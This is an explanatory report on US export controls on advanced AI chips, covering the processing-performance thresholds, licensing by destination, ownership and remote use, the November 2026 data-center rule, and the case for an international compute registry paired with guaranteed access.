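# US export controls on AI chips and the case for an international compute registry with guaranteed access

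## Why computing power can be governed, and how export law works

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The restrictions began in October 2022 and fall most heavily on China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. It has revised them many times, most recently in November 2026, when it extended them to data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Some researchers have proposed an international register of AI chips as an alternative or a supplement. Its members would accept checks and receive assured access to computing power in return.

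The export controls and the proposed registry both assume that governments can shape AI by controlling the hardware it runs on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) provides the framework that both sides of the debate now use. It argues that "compute", the field's shorthand for processing power, is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

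### What the chips do

An AI chip is a data-center processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are the H100, H200 and Blackwell series from the American company Nvidia. They descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens and can do many simple calculations at once. That suits neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, because they consist largely of numbers called weights, and running the network requires an enormous number of multiplications and additions with those weights.

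Training sets a model's weights. The developer runs examples through the model, measures its errors, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability of its time, is far too big a job for a single chip. In 2023 a US executive order required developers to notify the government of any training run above 10^26 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a run of that size would take one chip roughly three thousand years. Developers therefore split the work among thousands of chips, which must exchange results constantly and so are usually placed close together and linked by very fast connections.

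Running a trained model, called inference, takes much less computing per use than training it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. But a popular service needs many copies to answer millions of people, so inference uses more computing in total than training. Amazon's cloud division estimated that inference made up 90 percent of its AI workload, and Google attributed 60 percent of its machine-learning energy use to inference in each year from 2019 to 2021. A country cut off from AI chips would have trouble offering AI services widely as well as building its own models.

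Demand for computing power has grown much faster than chips have improved, and developers have made up the difference by buying more chips. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years.

### Four properties and a short list of suppliers

First, compute is detectable. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which Sastry and colleagues estimate would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Installations like that need large buildings, grid connections and permits, and many are visible from satellites. But an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images cannot show whether the machines inside are training a model or hosting websites.

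Computing power is also excludable, meaning one party can stop another from using it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and a chip busy with one customer's work cannot do another's at the same time. Ideas and files are harder to restrict. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, and a published algorithm or leaked model can spread at almost no cost. Because the power to exclude belongs to the holder of the chip, a government that wants to use it must act before the sale or keep some control over the buyer afterwards.

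Compute can also be measured. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, but nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent. How well the amount of compute predicts what a model can do is a separate, disputed question.

The last of the four properties is that the supply chain is concentrated. A few firms in a few countries control the steps that are hardest to replace.

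| Step | Leading firms | Home country | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing data-center GPUs | Nvidia | United States | Over 90 percent of the market |
| Building extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns | ASML | Netherlands | Sole maker |
| Fabricating advanced chips for outside customers | TSMC; Samsung | Taiwan; South Korea | About 90 and 10 percent in 2020 |
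| Renting out computing power | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | Dominant outside China |

Sastry and colleagues reported these positions from data for 2020 to 2023, and the exact shares will have changed since. Some steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three manufacturers. By comparison, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, one of the Cambridge institutes behind the paper, noted that each dual-use product covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that controls nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59. In 2022, AI chips for data centers made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a government can regulate them without affecting phones or cars.

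The United States does not control every chokepoint in the chip supply chain. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio point out in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (2024) that wafers, photomasks and specialized gases come mainly from China, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China has already answered US controls by restricting chipmaking materials. The US position depends in particular on cooperation from Taiwan and the Netherlands. According to a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, their cooperation is almost certain because both are so closely tied to the US supply chain.

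### Seeing, allocating, enforcing

Sastry and colleagues distinguished three ways a government can use compute to govern AI. It can gain visibility by learning who has enough compute to build advanced models. It can change who gets compute, for instance by subsidizing university researchers or denying chips to a rival. And it can enforce rules by cutting off a developer that breaks them or, more speculatively, by building limits into the chips.

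Export controls are mainly a tool of allocation, because they determine which countries' developers get chips. They provide visibility only as a by-product, through license applications and reports. The 2024 paper lists an international chip registry under visibility.

Most laws on dangerous products regulate their sale or use, but the paper argues for regulating AI hardware because regulating use comes too late for the worst cases. Once a model exists, a thief can copy its weights and run them on relatively few chips, where no regulator is likely to notice. Training a frontier model is much harder to hide. The argument is strongest for models that need a great deal of compute and weak for small, specialized ones, some of which may be dangerous too. The paper acknowledges this limit, as well as the risks of invading privacy, leaking commercial secrets and concentrating power in whoever controls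 the chips. Its authors disagreed about which of its proposals, if any, governments should adopt.

### From item to license

Under US export law, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out a series of questions for deciding whether exporting goods and technology with both civilian and military uses requires a license. The first is whether the EAR cover the item. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, if it is of US origin anywhere in the world, or if it is foreign-made but has certain links to American parts or technology. An item that meets this test does not necessarily need a license, which depends on the remaining questions.

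The exporter then classifies the item. The Commerce Control List assigns each listed product an Export Control Classification Number. AI chips above set performance thresholds fall under 3A090, and computers containing them fall under 4A090. Products subject to the EAR but not on the list are designated EAR99 and usually don't need an export license.

Whether an export needs a license also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A license can also be required after an item has left the United States, either to send it from one foreign country to another (a "reexport") or to change its user or use within one foreign country (a "transfer (in-country)"). Routing goods through a third country does not avoid the license requirements for China, because the law treats a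 shipment that passes through Singapore on its way to China as an export to China.

An end user may be restricted even if it is in a permitted destination. BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a bulletin from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, thirteen entities in all, in October 2023. As a result, foreign factories making chips for these entities need a BIS license before delivery. For AI chips, BIS also looks at where a buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered.

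The remaining test is end use, meaning what the buyer will do with the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which began the AI chip controls, covered chips bound for supercomputers in China. End-use tests generally depend on the exporter's "knowledge". Under the EAR, this includes awareness of a high probability that the item will be put to a prohibited use, so a seller cannot protect itself by declining to ask.

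A shipment of Blackwell chips to Japan shows how the tests combine under the rules now in force. If the buyer is an independent Japanese company serving Japanese customers, the sale needs no license on any of these grounds. If the buyer is the Japanese subsidiary of a Beijing company, it does, because of the parent. And if the buyer is independent but the seller knows that it will rent a large volume of compute to that same Beijing company, the sale again needs a license, this time because of the end use. Should the rental begin only after delivery, the duty to apply can fall on the operator of the data center, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule, makes explicit. (Readers of that rule will find "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where they expect "AI"; an executive order changed the official term.)

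When one of the tests requires a license, the exporter must apply for one unless the sale is covered by a license exception, which is a standing permission for a defined class of transactions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then judges the application by its license review policy. Under a "presumption of denial," the applicant should expect a refusal, so the requirement is close to a ban. Under "case-by-case" review, BIS weighs each application on its facts. The choice between these standards can matter more than the license requirement itself. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a license, but they now had a realistic chance of getting one.

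### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and a chip may travel from there to its buyer without entering the United States. The de minimis rule, one older basis for US jurisdiction, generally covers a foreign-made product if controlled American components or bundled software make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to countries such as Iran and North Korea. A chip leaving a Taiwanese factory might contain no American components.

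The foreign direct product rule depends instead on how a manufacturer made the chip. The version for advanced computing, which the Bureau of Industry and Security sets out in section 734.9(h) of the EAR, has a product condition and a destination condition. To meet the product condition, the chip must fall under one of the controlled classifications. It must also either be the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, or come from a foreign plant where the plant itself or a major component of it is the direct product of listed US technology or software. The destination condition is met if the seller knows that the chip is going anywhere in the world.

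Leading AI chips almost always meet the first condition, because advanced factories in Taiwan use American production equipment and chip designers everywhere use American design software. The second condition excludes practically nothing. A Taiwanese company shipping a Taiwanese-made chip to Shanghai therefore needs permission from Washington. The same chip going to an ordinary buyer in Tokyo is also subject to the EAR but needs no license. A client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), called it a major development that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026.

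A manufacturer may not know what a customer's chip is for, and the customer may lie about it. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule aimed at chip factories and the firms that package and test chips. These companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip, and the November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is based in certain countries.

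The rule would not cover a factory that used neither American tools nor American software, which gives China a reason to build one. Critics quoted in the 2024 paper feared that the controls would speed up that effort, while others replied that China had been pursuing it long before 2022.

### Why checks and access come as a pair

Much of the policy in the 2024 paper has since changed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on reporting. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explained at the time that the rule would give companies and countries access to large clusters if they accepted certain security measures. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. It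 is still the closest US law has come to offering access in exchange for safeguards.

The international proposals would set up a similar exchange between states. A compute registry is a maintained record of which AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. An access guarantee is a commitment that a state or user who meets stated conditions can obtain or keep using computing power.

Advocates pair a registry with guaranteed access because each side of the bargain wants something different. A registry asks governments and companies to disclose sensitive information, and many countries suspect that such schemes serve the countries that lead in AI. France's AI Commission complained that the Biden order would reinforce American dominance by slowing AI development elsewhere. Bernabei and colleagues observed that developing states worry about falling behind in the race for compute and have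 asked at the United Nations for shared access. They discuss as a model the International Atomic Energy Agency, which spreads the benefits of nuclear technology and inspects its use. An "IAEA for AI" would give states without chips a reason to accept inspection and give supplying states some assurance about where the promised chips were going.

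## Which chips are controlled: the performance thresholds

Whether a chip falls under classification 3A090 depends mainly on two numbers, its total processing performance and its performance density. Anyone who has the manufacturer's data sheet and knows the chip's size can calculate both. BIS has changed the limits several times since October 2022, more than once because Nvidia had designed a powerful chip to fall just outside them.

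### Two formulas

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. It counts steps in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The technical notes to 3A090 define the measure this way:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of these multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 reflects that engineers count each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Data sheets already include the factor of 2, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length.

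Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so TPP corrects for this by multiplying operations per second by bit length. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and its TPP is about 15,830 either way. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts.

The legal definition of TPP uses a chip's speed without "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. The most prominent figures in Nvidia's data sheets assume sparsity, so using them overstates TPP. For the H100, the 8-bit speed with sparsity is 3,958 trillion operations a second, which would give a TPP of about 31,700.

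Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters, counting only silicon that has the three-dimensional transistors of modern factories. The H100 has 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4. The present cut-offs date from October 2023:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
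| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip needs to match only one row to be controlled. Both paragraphs exclude chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers and have a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 is a video game card, but 3A090.a covers it because its TPP is about 5,285. Nvidia responded with a slower version for China, the 4090 D, which has a TPP of about 4,700.

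The next table gives figures, calculated from the makers' specifications, for the chips that matter most in the history of the rules. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip reads from and writes to its memory. Link speed is how fast it exchanges data with neighboring AI chips.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 400 |
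| Nvidia H100 | 15,830 | 3,350 | 900 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,830 | 3,350 | 400 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,830 | 4,800 | 900 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | 896 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

### From the A100 to the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set its first thresholds around Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020. Its October 2022 rule required a license to export a chip to China if the chip had a processing performance of at least 4,800, on the measure that later became TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 narrowly met both conditions. BIS included the second because large training runs depend on fast links between chips.

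The rule controlled only chips that met both conditions. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it added the H800, which had the same link speed but more than three times the rule's TPP threshold. Chinese companies could still lawfully buy it a year after the rule was introduced.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the link-speed condition and replaced the four original subparagraphs with two simpler ones, .a and .b. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a license, so the A800 and H800 became controlled. Buyers could still have matched a restricted chip by combining several smaller ones that each stayed below 4,800, so the bureau also added a measure of performance density, or computing power relative to chip size. A small chip with high performance density now needs a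 license at a TPP of 1,600.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which stayed outside the rule by putting modest computing power on a very large chip. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 line, and because the chip is as large as the H100, its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 line. The same computing power on 700 square millimeters of silicon would have a density of 3.4 and fall under 3A090.b, and on 400 square millimeters it would reach 5.92 and fall under 3A090.a. Nvidia kept the H100's fast links and gave the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100, since the 2023 rule limited neither.

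### Memory enters the rules

AI chips hold a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Until late 2024, the controls covered finished processors that contained HBM but not the stacks themselves, so a Chinese chip designer could buy stacks separately and attach them to its own processors. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added paragraph 3A090.c, which controls memory stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded that threshold. The new paragraph did not apply to memory already mounted in a finished AI chip, so for a few months Nvidia could ship H20s to China without a license, although a supplier could not have shipped the same memory stacks separately.

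In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the government now required a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government imposed the requirement in a letter to the company and did not change the thresholds in 3A090. It later agreed to license some H20 sales.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the controls. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and BIS then set limits that the H200 meets. Applications to export chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second became eligible for case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The H200 is at about three quarters of each limit. AMD's MI325X, the other example in the rule, has a TPP within half a percent of the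 limit, which suggests that BIS chose 21,000 with that chip in mind. The B200 exceeds the TPP limit by 71 percent and the bandwidth limit by 23 percent, so applications for it still face a presumption of denial.

BIS wrote the memory definition to be hard to evade. It counts all traffic between the processor and its memory chips, whether HBM in the same package or cheaper memory outside it. Any memory traffic that a designer leaves out of this total must be counted as "interconnect bandwidth". Applicants must also report interconnect bandwidth, which the 2022 rule used to decide which chips were controlled, but there is no longer a ceiling on it.

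Nvidia could not sell another chip made only for China, as the H20 was, under the 2026 rule, even if the chip met the performance limits. Half a B200, with one of its two silicon dies and half its memory, would meet them, with a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000. But the rule covers only products that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. It also caps a product's total shipments to China at half of what American customers have received, so a chip with no American sales would have a cap of zero. BIS apparently drew on its experience with the A800 and the H20 in setting these conditions.

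### Twelve million, in chips

All these limits apply to a single chip. The November 2026 rule on remote access adds one for the data center. An operator needs a license when it provides companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country with more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP, according to the Morrison Foerster alert described earlier. BIS instructs license applicants to calculate aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of each chip, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations.

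| Chip | TPP each | Chips at the limit | Racks of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,830 | 758 | n/a |
| Blackwell, in a GB200 rack | 40,000 | 300 | 4.2 |
| Blackwell Ultra, in a GB300 rack | 60,000 | 200 | 2.8 |

The Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks run slightly faster than the B200 sold for ordinary servers, so each has a TPP of 40,000 instead of 36,000. Four full racks have an aggregate TPP of 11,520,000, which is under the limit, but a fifth would exceed it. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule also used aggregate TPP. According to a summary on the legal website JD Supra, exporters using one of the rule's exceptions had to notify BIS before any shipment with a total of 3,200,000 or more, or about 200 H100s.

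The last row shows how TPP can overstate a chip's performance in training. Blackwell Ultra has a TPP of 60,000 because it is exceptionally fast on 4-bit numbers and TPP uses the highest score at any bit length. At 8 or 16 bits, which are more common in training, it would score about 40,000. Analysts often express computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would supply the same amount. A Blackwell Ultra equals 3.8 H100s by TPP, but only about 2.5 for 16-bit training.

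Dividing the limit of 12,000,000 by 16 bits gives 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, would take more than four years at that speed, and a decade is more realistic because real clusters run well below their peak. The limit therefore rules out a Chinese company training a frontier model from scratch in one such data center, but it leaves room for smaller training runs and a good deal of inference. If one copy of a large model takes about three dozen chips, in line with Sastry and colleagues' estimate, 758 H100s could run about twenty copies at once.

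### What a fixed number misses

The effect of a fixed threshold changes as chips and training methods improve. In 2022, a TPP of 4,800 described the best chip most companies could buy. A Blackwell Ultra chip now has more than twelve times that, and even an expensive gaming card exceeds the threshold. If BIS never raises it, the gap between the best chip China can buy freely and the best chip in the world will keep growing, which may be what the US government wants, but the controls will also cover more consumer products. Better training methods also produce a better model from the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit like 12,000,000 allows more capable models over time.

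TPP is also a poor guide to inference performance. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. If a model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them all 48 times a second and an H20 can do so 57 times. For a single user, the H20 can therefore write almost 20 percent faster, although its TPP is only 15 percent of the H100's. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users together, because each reading of the weights then serves all of them and arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Processing a long prompt also depends mostly on arithmetic speed. Still, the H20 was much better at running models than one would expect from its TPP, and this mattered more as companies devoted more of their computing to inference. The memory limits of 2025 and 2026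 partly correct for this. The Bureau of Industry and Security also wrote in November 2026 that it was targeting computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models, though it still measures that power by TPP alone.

Buyers can also make up for weak chips by using more of them. By TPP, seven H20s slightly exceed one H100, and their fast links let them work together. Using more chips takes more electricity, floor space and networking, so the density rule makes this workaround more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Buyers still use it. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) described rule-compliant cards and rentals abroad as China's two ways of getting Nvidia computing power, and reported that both were running short.

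The data-center limit addresses the number of chips directly, but it covers only chips classified under 3A090 and the computers that contain them. On that wording, a foreign data center filled only with H20s would fall outside the limit at any size, even though 10,000 H20s have an aggregate TPP of almost 24,000,000.

Distance between data centers is a harder problem. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the largest clusters no longer fit within single data centers and that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to join sites in different regions. BIS anticipated this by counting "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company could still rent computing power just under the 12,000,000 threshold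 from each of several unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model this way because the chips could not exchange results fast enough, but the separation hardly matters for inference, since each copy of a model runs independently.

### Why use simple numbers at all

With TPP, the factory, the distributor and BIS all get the same answer from the same data sheet, and a laboratory can check it. A test based on what each chip is good for, or on how capable the models trained on it are, would be harder for chipmakers to design around. But the result would depend on an official's opinion and on software that changes every month, and a factory in Taiwan could not apply the test before shipping.

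In comments on the 2022 rule, companies asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to simplify it. One warned that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, and that other firms would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS rejected the criticism but simplified the calculation. It also replaced a catch-all for other products that "meet or exceed" the chip limits with a list of nine classifications, and told exporters to put the classification on the invoice so that foreign buyers would know what they had received.

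A precise threshold does tell designers exactly what limits a chip must stay within to avoid controls. Nvidia sold the A800 for about a year before BIS restricted it, and the H20 for somewhat longer. Some of the delay in restricting such chips comes from consulting industry, and giving companies more notice of a new threshold would lengthen it. BIS argued in 2023 that a six-month delay to the original rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components.

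The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has scheduled threshold changes in advance once. Its January 2025 rule for chip factories, as first issued, let a factory treat a chip as uncontrolled if it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, that limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A similar schedule for total processing performance (TPP) would keep ordinary products from becoming controlled as chips improve. BIS would first have to decide whether to keep China a constant distance behind the best chips or let the gap grow, and the thresholds so far have done some of each.

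## Who needs a license: destinations, owners and remote users

A chip above the 3A090 thresholds can need a US license because of the country it is going to, the company that owns the buyer, or the customers who will use it over a network. Any one of these reasons is enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with destination in 2022. It added ownership in 2023 and remote use in November 2026, both times to stop Chinese companies from gaining access abroad to chips they could not import.

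### Restricted countries

The destination test covers Macau, three BIS country groups, and five countries that BIS named in November 2026. Country Group D:5, which contains the arms-embargoed countries, gets the strictest treatment. It has more than 20 members, including China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national security or missile proliferation concerns. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restored the license requirement for all three groups after the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule had replaced it with a worldwide one.

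Countries can move between groups for diplomatic reasons, which changes the chip rules that apply to them. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from D:4 to A:5, whose members qualify for more license exceptions. The country is building some of the largest data centers outside the United States and China. Under the restored list of groups, it now appears to fall outside the destination test.

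The five countries added in November are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None is under an arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose them because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that controlled chips might reach buyers or uses the law does not allow. Exporters now need a license to ship AI chips to these countries or to transfer them within one. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

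A sale needs no country-based license if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States, but the exporter must report the sale. A Malaysian company building a data center near Kuala Lumpur therefore needs a license for its chips, even if all its customers are Malaysian, while an American cloud company building in the same place does not.

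BIS also warned that if governments tolerate evasion of the rule, it may restrict imports from their countries, require licenses for more chips, downgrade their status in the export control system or put individual companies on the Entity List. A country outside the five therefore has a reason to police its own data centers before BIS adds it to that group.

### Owners

If license requirements depended only on destination, a Beijing company could avoid them by having its chips delivered to a subsidiary in Germany. Since November 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security has therefore also required a license for sales anywhere outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

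The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain. If a Shenzhen company owns a Singapore holding company, and the holding company owns the German buyer, the sale to Germany needs a license. A Chinese investor with a 10 percent stake is not a parent in the ordinary sense, so that investment alone should not trigger the requirement. A start-up that moved from Beijing to Singapore is harder to judge. It does not trigger the requirement if its headquarters really is in Singapore and no Chinese company owns it, but the exporter has to decide whether the move was genuine. The November rule adds to this work by requiring exporters, chip factories and data centers to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

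When a country is removed from D:5, the ownership test no longer applies to its companies. The State Department removed Cambodia from its list of embargoed countries in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security then changed its own list to match. A Cambodian company's subsidiary in Germany can now buy AI chips on the same terms as a German company.

For about a year, many exporters were unsure whether the ownership test was still in force. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had moved the test for the most powerful chips, those in 3A090.a, from the section of the regulations on restricted buyers to the section that set up the new worldwide license requirement. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. Companies then asked whether the ownership test had lapsed too. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements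 extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) attributes this question to confusion across the industry.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The ownership test was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never suspended the test. Genuine data center operators that already had such chips and otherwise follow the regulations may keep using, storing and servicing them "until further notice". This does not cover new purchases, and BIS did not forgive exporters' past unlicensed sales. It referred readers to its procedure for companies that want to report their own violations.

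Chinese-owned buyers outside China have little chance of getting a license. In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on some sales to China but kept a presumption of denial for these buyers. A Chinese company may therefore be allowed to install H200s in Shanghai and still expect a refusal for the same chips at its Frankfurt subsidiary.

### Why renting was legal

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could usually rent one in another country. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. Export law applies to the movement of goods, software and technology. When an engineer in Beijing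 runs a program on a chip in Singapore, the chip stays in Singapore and only data crosses the border.

BIS took a similar view of software. If an American company let foreign customers use a program on its servers, no export occurred as long as they could not download the program or receive its code. When BIS issued these opinions, few people imagined that renting computing power could be a national security issue. Chinese AI developers later gained the most from them, because they could train models on chips they were not allowed to own.

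The November rule leaves the old opinions partly in effect. BIS still does not require a license for the rental itself, but it does require one for delivering a chip that will go into a rental business of a certain size and kind. This new control, in section 744.24 of the regulations, applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. A chip that Nvidia sells to a data center in Virginia has not been exported, so on that wording, a Beijing company can rent any number of Blackwell chips there without triggering the section.

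### Section 744.24, step by step

The section covers the AI chips in 3A090, the computers in 4A090, and products that meet the same chip limits but fall under another classification, usually because they include encryption. It also covers the related software and technology, but not memory stacks sold separately.

The party shipping or transferring the item needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, a distributor and then a data center, and each seller's duty depends on what that seller knew or had strong reason to suspect. According to Morrison Foerster, no seller in the chain can rely on the de minimis rule, so a controlled American chip stays controlled after a foreign company builds it into a server.

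The seller must then consider who will use the computing power and how much they will get. This use test covers the same companies as the ownership test, those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. It counts both direct and indirect access, so a Beijing company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a reseller in Dubai. The limit is 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP, or 758 H200s. Suppose a German data center rents 500 H200s to Alibaba and another 500 to Tencent. Each customer is under the limit with about 7,900,000, but their total of about 15,800,000 is over it. BIS says the control applies to data centers that supply "companies" in these countries, which suggests that the operator must add the two together. Morrison Foerster expects the aggregation method to be one of the main subjects of public comments.

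TPP measures speed, so the limit doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A customer who uses 700 H200s for a year stays below it, while one who uses 800 for an afternoon exceeds it, despite doing far less computing.

Operators with several sites must also decide whether their data centers are "linked" and so count as one. Most large cloud companies run their sites as a single system so that they can move work to wherever capacity is free. An operator that uses 400 H200s at each of two linked sites to serve Chinese customers would exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that such companies consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest of their business.

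The section also covers changes of use after delivery. Suppose a data center buys chips to serve European customers and signs a contract with a Chinese company two years later. The new use counts as a transfer within the country and can require a license, even though nothing is shipped. The operator must apply for any license required, even if it had no part in the original sale.

Data centers that were already serving such customers above the limit before the rule's publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. BIS says that an operator who misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This seems to refer mainly to future chip purchases, which may give operators a stronger reason to comply, since a data center that cannot buy new chips soon falls behind. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS made contestable claims about whether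 earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful. Many operators had relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

The main exception is for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products a shopper sees or which video plays next. BIS does not consider them a comparable threat to national security. The exception matters a great deal to companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, whose apps depend on recommendations. It is hard to police because the same chips can rank videos in the evening and train a language model overnight. An operator relying on the exception needs a way to know what its customer is running, but many cloud companies promise not to monitor this. A smaller exception, which lasts 30 days and carries conditions, covers some shipments already in transit when the rule took effect.

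BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case. It issued the section as an interim final rule, which took effect on publication, November 19, 2026. The public has until January 19, 2027, to comment, and BIS may revise the rule in response.

The table applies the three tests to some sample transactions.

| Transaction | Test that requires a license | How BIS reviews it |
|---|---|---|
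| B200s to a Malaysian company serving Malaysian customers | Destination | Not a China case, so the policies below do not apply |
| B200s to an American cloud company in Malaysia serving Malaysian customers | None, but the exporter must report | No application |
| 1,000 B200s to the same American company, to rent to a Beijing company | Use | Case by case |
| 500 H200s to a German company, to rent to a Beijing company | None | No application |
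| B200s to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Germany | Ownership | Presumption of denial |
| B200s to a Beijing company in Shanghai | Destination and ownership | Presumption of denial |
| H200s from the United States to the same company in Shanghai | Destination and ownership | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |

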